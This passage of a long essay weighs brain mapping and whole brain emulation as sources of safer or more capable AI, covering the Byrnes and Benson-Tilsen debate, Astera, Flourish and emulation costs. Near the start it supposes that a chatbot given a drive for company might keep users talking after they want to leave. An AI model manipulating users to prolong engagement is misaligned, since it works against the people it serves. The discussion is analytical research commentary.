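Defining what counts as company is particularly difficult. A mouse relies on touch, but a robot rewarded for touch could get its reward by leaning against a mannequin. Byrnes recognises a form of this problem in the brain, since genes cannot specify in advance which thoughts will be about a friend. He suggests that parts of the brain learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions, so thinking of a friend can come to have some of the effect of the friend's presence. A developer would have to reproduce this learning mechanism as well as the drive for company.

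Even a faithful copy of a reward circuit might be undesirable. A chatbot that finds solitude unpleasant has a reason to keep users talking when they want to leave. Developers would probably do better to copy only selected parts of a drive and test whether the result works better than a simple reward written by hand.

### Would the maps also speed up AI?

The project would map the cortex along with the rest of the mouse brain and publish the data openly. In a 2026 exchange with Byrnes, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raised the problem that while safety researchers searched the map for clues about motives, someone else could build a rough model of the mouse's cortex, enlarge it and train it. Benson-Tilsen argues that unfinished emulation work is likely to make AI more capable before it makes AI safer.

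Byrnes accepts that even his ideal mapping project might bring dangerous AI closer, but he thinks the risk is small enough to take. He distinguishes research on how an AI pursues a reward from research on what the reward should be. Somebody has to solve the first problem before anyone can build superhuman AI, so publishing a solution speeds up its arrival. But a company could build such an AI without ever learning how to reward compassion, so safety researchers have to work on that deliberately.

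Benson-Tilsen distrusts this kind of bargain because, he says, AI safety researchers have often accepted a little extra progress in capability in return for a promised gain in safety, with bad results. He compares a funder to someone in a used car lot who knows there is probably a good deal somewhere but can't tell which car it is. Byrnes replies that the poor record justifies suspicion, but that people still have to judge each argument on its merits. Benson-Tilsen is unsure whether connectomics alone would do harm, and his main argument is against projects that aim for a complete human emulation, so the two disagree less than this exchange suggests.

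Byrnes's distinction between pursuing and choosing rewards is sensible but imperfect. Marblestone and Payne list play among the behaviours that the deeper circuits encourage, and play helps young animals learn, so a reward function copied from such a circuit could make an AI better at learning as well as more sociable. Payne's company, E11 Bio (2024), also expects larger capability gains than Byrnes does, and promotes brain maps as a source of "human-like capabilities such as continual learning and energy efficiency" as well as safer AI. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the fly's wiring helped a network even though the researchers had discarded the connection strengths, so a wiring map may be useful for AI without revealing a learning rule.

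One compromise would be to map or publish only the hypothalamus, the brainstem and their nearest connections. This would keep much of the information Byrnes wants and leave out most of the cortex. However, the data would be less useful for medicine and might not show how the two subsystems communicate.

### Would copied drives give an AI human values?

A drive's effect depends on the learner that has it. A human child with social instincts also has a body, depends on adults for years and grows up among people of similar strength. An AI with the same reward function might have none of these, and it could find ways to satisfy the drive that no child could. Byrnes bases his case on the more modest claim that some people are kind and make the world better, so a sufficiently human-like AI could do so too. Making an AI sufficiently human-like would still require solving many open problems.

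The choice of rodents adds to the difficulty. Byrnes is seriously concerned that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which are much closer to us than mice or naked mole-rats. Researchers could learn from the rodent maps how a social drive works in general, but the maps may not include the particular drives that support human morality.

Benson-Tilsen's deeper objection is that a very intelligent AI could reconsider its goals and alter its own workings, so its original drives may not determine what it eventually does. He doubts that anyone can understand values without understanding how they survive this process. He also thinks research on reward functions is fairly safe to publish, partly because it avoids the central questions about intelligence. Byrnes answers that every generation hands power to its successors without a guarantee that its values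 will survive. Parents try to raise children with good dispositions but cannot foresee what they will decide. Benson-Tilsen replies that children share our values because they are human, and that designing a mind from scratch is a different problem. This reply seems right, because children already have the human nature that the mapping project is trying to reproduce.

Intact social drives also don't prevent people from doing harm. Loyalty to one group can encourage cruelty to another, and male prairie voles similarly become aggressive towards strangers after mating. Byrnes does not claim that human-like drives would guarantee a good outcome. He expects humanity to fail at making superhuman AI safe, and argues that people should compare the available plans instead of rejecting any that might fail. But ordinary human faults could be disastrous in an AI with much more power than any person,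 so engineers might want to leave out some drives and strengthen others. They would then be designing a new set of motives, and human history would not be evidence that it works.

Language models present a more practical challenge to the proposal, because they already contain a lot of knowledge about human values. A model with no circuit for loneliness can still explain why a bereaved neighbour might want company. Marblestone and Payne reply, in effect, that knowing about values doesn't motivate a model to act on them. They compare today's training methods to teaching a sociopath to act cooperatively, and say that training on human feedback seems to leave a model's internal drives untouched. That is probably too strong, since this training changes the same weights that produce all the model's behaviour. But developers cannot yet reliably tell what motives the training creates. If they learn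 to turn a model's knowledge of kindness into a dependable motive, they will have little need to map a mouse's reward circuits for this purpose.

Byrnes is more concerned with future AI that learns mainly by trial and error and plans ahead. Somebody would have to write a reward function for such AI, and maps of the human brain would be the most relevant to writing it. But he hopes for a basic human map only around 2040, and perhaps not until after 2050. He thinks there is a somewhat less than 50% chance that superhuman AI is more than 20 years away, so by his estimates the map could easily arrive too late. Byrnes thinks this is a reason to start early, because researchers will also need years to interpret the data.

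## What AI developers could take from an unfinished or finished human emulation

Benson-Tilsen's exchange with Byrnes about brain maps grew out of a broader 2026 argument that research towards a human emulation is harmful unless it fully succeeds. A similar forecast came out of the 2011 workshop. Benson-Tilsen explains in more detail how unfinished work would reach AI developers, and why the AI they built from it would be less human than the brain it came from. A finished emulation raises different questions, mainly how much it would cost to run and whether developers could make a cheaper copy.

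### From partial emulation to AI

Benson-Tilsen's argument has five steps:

1. Emulation advances piecemeal. Deep brain regions, rare cell types and slow changes in neurons are much harder to measure than the rest, so knowledge of them will lag behind.
2. Partial emulations therefore come before a whole one. A partial emulation could be as small as a model of one neuron that stays accurate for a long time.
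3. Researchers fill the remaining gaps by training the model to perform well, because they lack the measurements to fill them from biology.
4. This makes the model more capable but less human, since it is easier to find a mechanism that works than to find the one a human brain uses.
5. AI developers can copy the model or the methods behind it, enlarge it and train it further. They don't need to finish emulating the brain.

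The first two steps are hard to dispute, because research on worms, flies and mice has produced many partial models and no complete one. The third is already common. Lappalainen and colleagues trained their model of fly vision on a task to find its missing values, and Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* discusses using machine learning to study how to recover a network's function from an incomplete scan.

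The fly model also supports the fourth step. Versions with cells that preferred the wrong direction of movement did the task almost as well, and researchers could find the error only by recording from living flies. Nobody can make such recordings for most neurons in a human brain, so training could introduce many similar errors without anyone noticing. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves like the original person for 30 seconds and then slowly drifts, because its neurons learn by rules that came from training rather than from a brain.

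The fifth step has the least evidence. Hobbyists connected the male fly's wiring to video games within days of its publication, so copying can be quick. But nobody has yet turned a partial emulation into a competitive AI system, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that partial emulations might be harder to exploit than the argument assumes.

A project could try to block this step by keeping its work secret until it succeeded. Benson-Tilsen doubts that such a large project could prevent leaks for the many years it would need. Even a team that never built a partial emulation would create the tools for one, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex.

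### Enlarging a mouse cortex

Benson-Tilsen's main example is a mouse cortex that somebody else enlarges and trains. One reader objected that an emulated mouse would never become superintelligent, however long it ran, but Benson-Tilsen is worried about the enlarged cortex.

The mouse cortex simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute thinks much larger models are achievable. Suppose a future model the size of the Fugaku simulation were accurate and could learn. If its neurons were simpler than Fugaku's and each synapse took about 20 bytes to store, it would fit in the memory of roughly seven H100s, the leading AI processors of 2023. Thousands of companies and universities could afford to run it.

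The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so the model would have to be about 1,800 times larger to match it. At the same 20 bytes per synapse, the larger model would need about 12,000 H100s, which a large AI company could easily afford.

But the developer would have to decide how to connect 1,800 mouse cortices into one large cortex, and a map of a mouse brain doesn't contain that information. The developer would have to find most of the new connections through training, as in Benson-Tilsen's third and fourth steps. The developer would probably also leave out the hypothalamus and brainstem, so the system would lack even a mouse's social drives.

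Training might also be slow, because a model that imitates the brain moment by moment has to hear the words of a sentence in order, whereas a transformer can process a long passage all at once during training. In a year of nonstop speech at human speed, the enlarged cortex would hear about 79 million words. Llama 3.1's training text was roughly 140,000 times as long. The enlarged cortex would be worth training only if it learned far more from each word than a language model does, or if developers could train many copies at once and combine what they learned.

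The model's value in this example therefore depends on plasticity, the mouse's rules for changing synapses. Those rules would be valuable to a developer if they are what make animals such efficient learners and if they still work in a much larger network. If the model's synapses are fixed, the developer has a large, oddly wired network that still needs an ordinary training method. Cho and colleagues trained the fly's wiring with such a method, and the result was far from a practical system.

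The reader also argued that if an emulated chimpanzee somehow became superintelligent, it would probably treat people better than a scaled-up language model would. Benson-Tilsen answered that before anyone had a safe and powerful emulation, other people would already have the parts to build a powerful and unsafe AI.

### Reasons to doubt that partial emulations would help

Byrnes's view that a brain map mostly records what the brain has learned also counts against the usefulness of partial emulations. Language models already apply existing knowledge extremely well, and the valuable ability is working out something new. Benson-Tilsen largely agrees, and thinks an emulation accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. If they are right, the danger is limited to brain models that include learning. Most current models leave it out, so they should worry Benson-Tilsen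 less than a good account of plasticity in a single neuron would.

Another objection is that a complete description of a network doesn't explain how it works. AI developers can inspect every number inside a language model, and this hasn't given them a theory of intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt that a connectome would reveal the brain's algorithms, but Benson-Tilsen's argument doesn't require anyone to understand them. Developers routinely improve language models they don't fully understand by training them further, and they could do the same with a partial emulation if it responds to training.

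AI companies are also progressing quickly without emulation. Benson-Tilsen's answer, aimed at people who want emulated humans to protect the world from AI, is that their plan makes sense only if a human mind can do something important that AI can't. A successful project would put that ability into a computer, and Benson-Tilsen expects it to produce a partial version first that AI companies could obtain. If human minds have no such advantage, partial emulations would be fairly harmless, but a finished one would offer little protection.

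This is a strong reply to that plan but less convincing as a general claim about harm, because the crucial ability might appear only when nearly all the parts work together.

The estimate that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by only about a day is based on how little AI has borrowed from neuroscience so far. Benson-Tilsen doesn't dispute that AI has borrowed little, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough to offer much. If that is right, we should expect AI developers to borrow more as models of flies and mice improve. So far, better maps of the fly brain have led to some interesting experiments but no clear increase in useful ideas for AI.

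The remaining objection is that a copied brain would run too slowly. Byrnes argues that copying a brain without understanding it is impractical, because even the fastest modern computer can't simulate the 1972 video game Pong transistor by transistor in real time. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he contrasts copying with reverse-engineering, which means asking what each feature is for, such as why some neurons in a mouse's auditory cortex have oxytocin receptors.

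A human emulation might still run in real time if simplified neurons are accurate enough. But researchers would have to know which details they could safely leave out, and AI developers could use that knowledge too. So if Byrnes is right that pure copying is too slow, emulation becomes harder, but its partial results become more useful to AI. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that a project couldn't succeed by copying alone.

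### Astera and Flourish

At least two well-funded organisations are looking for the brain's algorithms without trying to emulate a person. One is Astera, a research institute co-founded by Jed McCaleb. Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for research on how the brain recognises faces and objects. McCaleb (2026) announced that Dileep George, formerly of Google DeepMind, would lead Astera's work on AGI, with more than $1 billion committed over the coming decade.

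Astera's *Neuro-AI* argues that AI needs more than additional computing power and data. The team is studying how an agent can keep learning from experience, how it works out which of its actions earned a reward, and how planning arises. It hopes to learn some of the answers from the structure and activity of the neocortex, the large outer part of the cortex.

Astera describes its goal as "human-like" AGI, but it measures progress with tasks that people still do much better than AI. An AI that succeeded at those tasks would be more capable, but its success would not show that it had human motives, or even that it solved the tasks the way people do.

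The neuroscience programme is based on an unusual theory, described in Astera's *Neuro*, that consciousness is the process by which the brain builds stable symbols for itself and for things in the world, and combines them into a model of reality. The team is mapping how the brain keeps track of objects, including how it separates what an object is from where it is. Astera's AI researchers could use the findings to design "world models", networks that predict how their surroundings will change, and then test the theory by how well those models work. The team also wants to know how the self acquires motivations, which is closer to Byrnes's interest in drives. Astera promises to publish its results, data and code, so any AI company could use them.

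Flourish is a startup with a more commercial aim. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) says investors valued it at $2.5 billion and Bezos provided about a fifth of the round. i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI* says the company's founders include Thomas Reardon, who led the original Internet Explorer team at Microsoft and later earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience.

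Flourish also has a link to MICrONS. Simplify's *Flourish AI* lists Joshua Vogelstein as a co-founder, and his brother Jacob managed MICrONS before launching Catalio, which invested in Flourish. The startup is building a system called Cortex AI and wants it to match the brain's computing capacity, learning efficiency and energy use. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants to collect data at several scales to help discover the brain's "core algorithm".

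The possible energy saving depends on the comparison. Flourish says a server GPU uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain, which is roughly the ratio between an H100's 700 watts and the brain's 20. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* puts the gap for training in the thousands. A training run that drew 10 megawatts for two months would use about 4,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 20 years. But a company trains a model once and can then serve millions of people, so the training energy per user may be modest.

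Reardon argues that the brain's efficiency comes from its architecture, not its hardware. Flourish could test this by running its model on the same GPUs as an ordinary model of equal ability and measuring the energy each one uses. If Flourish's model saved energy only on a special chip, much of the saving would be due to the hardware. The company is reportedly in talks with a chipmaker about running its model on consumer devices.

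Benson-Tilsen considers both organisations dangerous, but thinks emulation research would be safer if one of them had already found the brain's main algorithms. An emulation project would then have few secrets left to leak, and it might be worth racing to finish an emulation before anyone turned the algorithms into a very powerful AI.

### The cost of running a finished emulation

Binder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates the running costs of a finished human emulation, using per-neuron and per-synapse figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. Claude did much of the detailed accounting.

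The model updates 10,000 times a second. Each synapse needs about 8 operations per update, or 80,000 a second, and each neuron needs about 3.45 million operations a second. For the whole brain, this gives:

170 trillion synapses × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10¹⁹

86 billion neurons × 3.45 million = 0.03 × 10¹⁹

The total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 percent of it for synapses. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion operations of this kind a second, so the arithmetic alone would require about 200,000 H100s.

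The true number would at first be much higher, because the computer also has to fetch every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second. The original figures leave out long-term plasticity as well, and including it roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the memory. The memo then applies three savings:

| Version of the emulation | Main limit | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only, no long-term plasticity | Calculation | About 200,000 |
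| Every synapse updated at every step, with plasticity | Speed of memory | About 1 million |
| Synapses updated only when a spike arrives, using less precise numbers | Size of memory | About 40,000 |
| Weakest synapses also removed | Size of memory | About 20,000 |

Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives saves the most computation. At one spike a second, a synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The overall saving is much smaller than 800-fold, because the neurons still need updating at every step and GPUs handle scattered events poorly. According to the memo, the whole simulation should run 10 to 50 times more efficiently.

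After that, the emulation needs enough GPUs to hold all its synapses in memory, even when most of the synapses are idle. Removing the weakest synapses would halve the number of GPUs, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works without them. Some weak synapses may be new ones that would have grown stronger with experience, so removing them could damage learning in particular. At $2 per GPU per hour, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour without the weakest synapses and $80,000 with them.

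Adding GPUs wouldn't make the emulation much faster than about five times human speed. Each step simulates a tenth of a millisecond, and all the GPUs have to exchange signals before starting the next one. At five times human speed, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds, and calculating the neurons takes about 11 of those. At ten times, each step would have to finish within 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone.

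The emulation would also use far more energy than a brain. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, or 700,000 times as much. Copying the brain in detail doesn't reproduce its low energy use, which comes partly from the physical material that the software has to imitate. To get the energy savings that supporters of this research hope for, AI developers would have to extract a more efficient algorithm from the emulation.

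### Emulated people compared with AI

Binder compares the emulation with a senior professional who costs $200 an hour. At human speed, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour, or 200 times as much. At five times human speed, it does five hours of work for the same $40,000, so each hour of work still costs 40 times as much as the professional's.

The cost difference is larger when the emulation is compared with AI. Suppose a person needs three hours to write a 2,000-word memo. Having the emulation write it would cost $120,000 at human speed or $24,000 at five times human speed. A language model would need about 3,000 tokens, which would cost 3 to 9 cents at the prices Binder uses. The cost may be higher because many models produce a lot of hidden reasoning first, but even 100,000 tokens would cost no more than about $3.

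The 20,000 GPUs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, assuming each copy takes 8 to 16 GPUs. According to the memo's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One percent of them could run 20 emulated people.

An emulation would therefore be worth running only for something that requires a particular person, such as that person's judgement or values. Developers would probably also have AI that was better at most tasks before they had an emulation. Binder estimates that even with superhuman AI doing all the intellectual work, a human emulation would take at least six months, and quite possibly more than a year, because laboratory-grown neurons need time to mature and brains take time to scan.

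A developer could try to enlarge or edit the emulation to make it superhuman while keeping its human values. Binder doubts that this would be easier than making ordinary AI safe, because small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and greatly increasing someone's intelligence would be a much bigger change. Every improvement would raise the problem in Benson-Tilsen's fourth step, since testing the emulation's abilities can show that the change worked but not that it preserved the person's motives.

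### Could a cheaper copy keep the person?

Most of the computation in an emulation may be unnecessary for thinking. In 2020, Joe Carlsmith's central estimate was that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. The full simulation would need 14,000 times as many, and the version with all the memo's savings about 600 times as many. Fifteen H100s could do 10¹⁵ operations a second for about $30 an hour, which would make an emulated mind much cheaper than a human professional. But Carlsmith estimated only the computing power, so someone would still have to find a program that could run on so little. That program might match human ability without resembling any particular human.

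Distillation is one way to look for it. The emulation acts as a teacher, and developers train a smaller network, the student, to reproduce what it does. They could proceed as follows:

1. Run the emulation in many situations and record the activity of each brain region.
2. Train a small network for each region to predict its output from its input.
3. Connect the small networks and correct the errors that appear when they run together.
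4. Compare the student's behaviour with the emulation's in new situations.

The closest existing example is the digital twin of mouse visual cortex, although it was trained on data from a living brain rather than an emulation. Stanford Medicine (2025) reports that one of the twin's developers expects there will eventually be digital twins of at least parts of the human brain.

Recording activity inside the emulation would make it much easier to train a student AI to imitate it. If the emulation's neurons fire once a second on average, it produces 86 billion spikes a second, while the person it copies might say two or three words. The spikes contain a lot of repetition, but they provide far more information than the words about what the student should be doing. If the brain doesn't divide neatly into regions, developers may have to rely on behaviour alone, and training would take much longer.

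Examples of long periods also cost far more than examples of short ones. A million examples of the emulation responding for ten seconds add up to about 2,800 hours of its experience, which would cost around $22 million at five times human speed. The same money would buy fewer than four examples of a whole month, too few to learn how the person changes in response to everything that might happen in a month.

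Suppose the emulated person is a judge. A student model trained on short examples of the judge's behaviour might give the same first reaction to a new case, in the same words. But if the judge reads about a wrongful conviction and gradually loses confidence in eyewitnesses, the student has to reproduce that change too. The change depends on which memories last, how they interact and how the judge feels about them later. A small error at each stage would affect everything the student learned afterwards. Binder therefore thinks a few seconds of behaviour could probably be distilled at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about months or years.

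A developer who needs only a few seconds of convincing behaviour could more cheaply train a language model on the person's writing and speech. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 predicts that this would work well. A distilled emulation might do better in unfamiliar situations because it would also have learned from the person's brain activity. But making one could require running an emulated person through years of experience just to collect training data, which would be a serious moral problem if that person were conscious.

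### How long each version would stay human-like

The systems described above would be human-like in different ways and for different lengths of time. These are rough judgements, because none of the systems exists:

| System | What would be human-like | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged mouse cortex trained on tasks | Possibly some of the way it learns, but not its motives | No particular period |
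| Human emulation with fixed synapses | One person's behaviour, internal representation and immediate motives | Seconds, perhaps a minute or two |
| Human emulation whose learning rules came from training | The same at first, with growing differences as it learns | Unknown, perhaps minutes or hours |
| Human emulation with accurate plasticity | Behaviour, representation and motives, including how they change | Potentially years |
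| Student distilled from short examples | Behaviour, and representation if it learned from brain activity | Seconds, perhaps minutes |
| Student distilled from long runs | Possibly also how beliefs and motives change | Months, if developers could afford enough runs |

A short-lived emulation could still be useful if many copies worked together. Each copy would work until it began to drift, then write notes for the next one and stop. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's argument suggested that such a team might be more trustworthy than AI, since a person can judge the work of other copies. The two discussed how long each copy would have to last for the team to protect the world from dangerous AI within five years.

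Benson-Tilsen was very doubtful about copies lasting two minutes, and still quite doubtful about 30 minutes. Five to ten hours seemed just about plausible, and a month was probably enough. Hard problems take a long time to understand. Benson-Tilsen suggested asking scientists who had solved a problem in six months whether their colleagues could have finished it from the notes they had at month three. A team could avoid some of the repeated learning by briefing one copy for eight hours, saving its state and starting every later copy from there. That works only if the emulation can learn during the briefing, which a version with fixed synapses couldn't do.

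The kind of error matters as much as how soon it appears. Random noise in each neuron might average out, but Benson-Tilsen expects whole processes to be missing or distorted, so that an emulated person might fail to form new concepts or feel no dread at something that should frighten them. A short conversation might not reveal either problem. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute at MIT says scientists have not agreed on what would make an emulation good enough.
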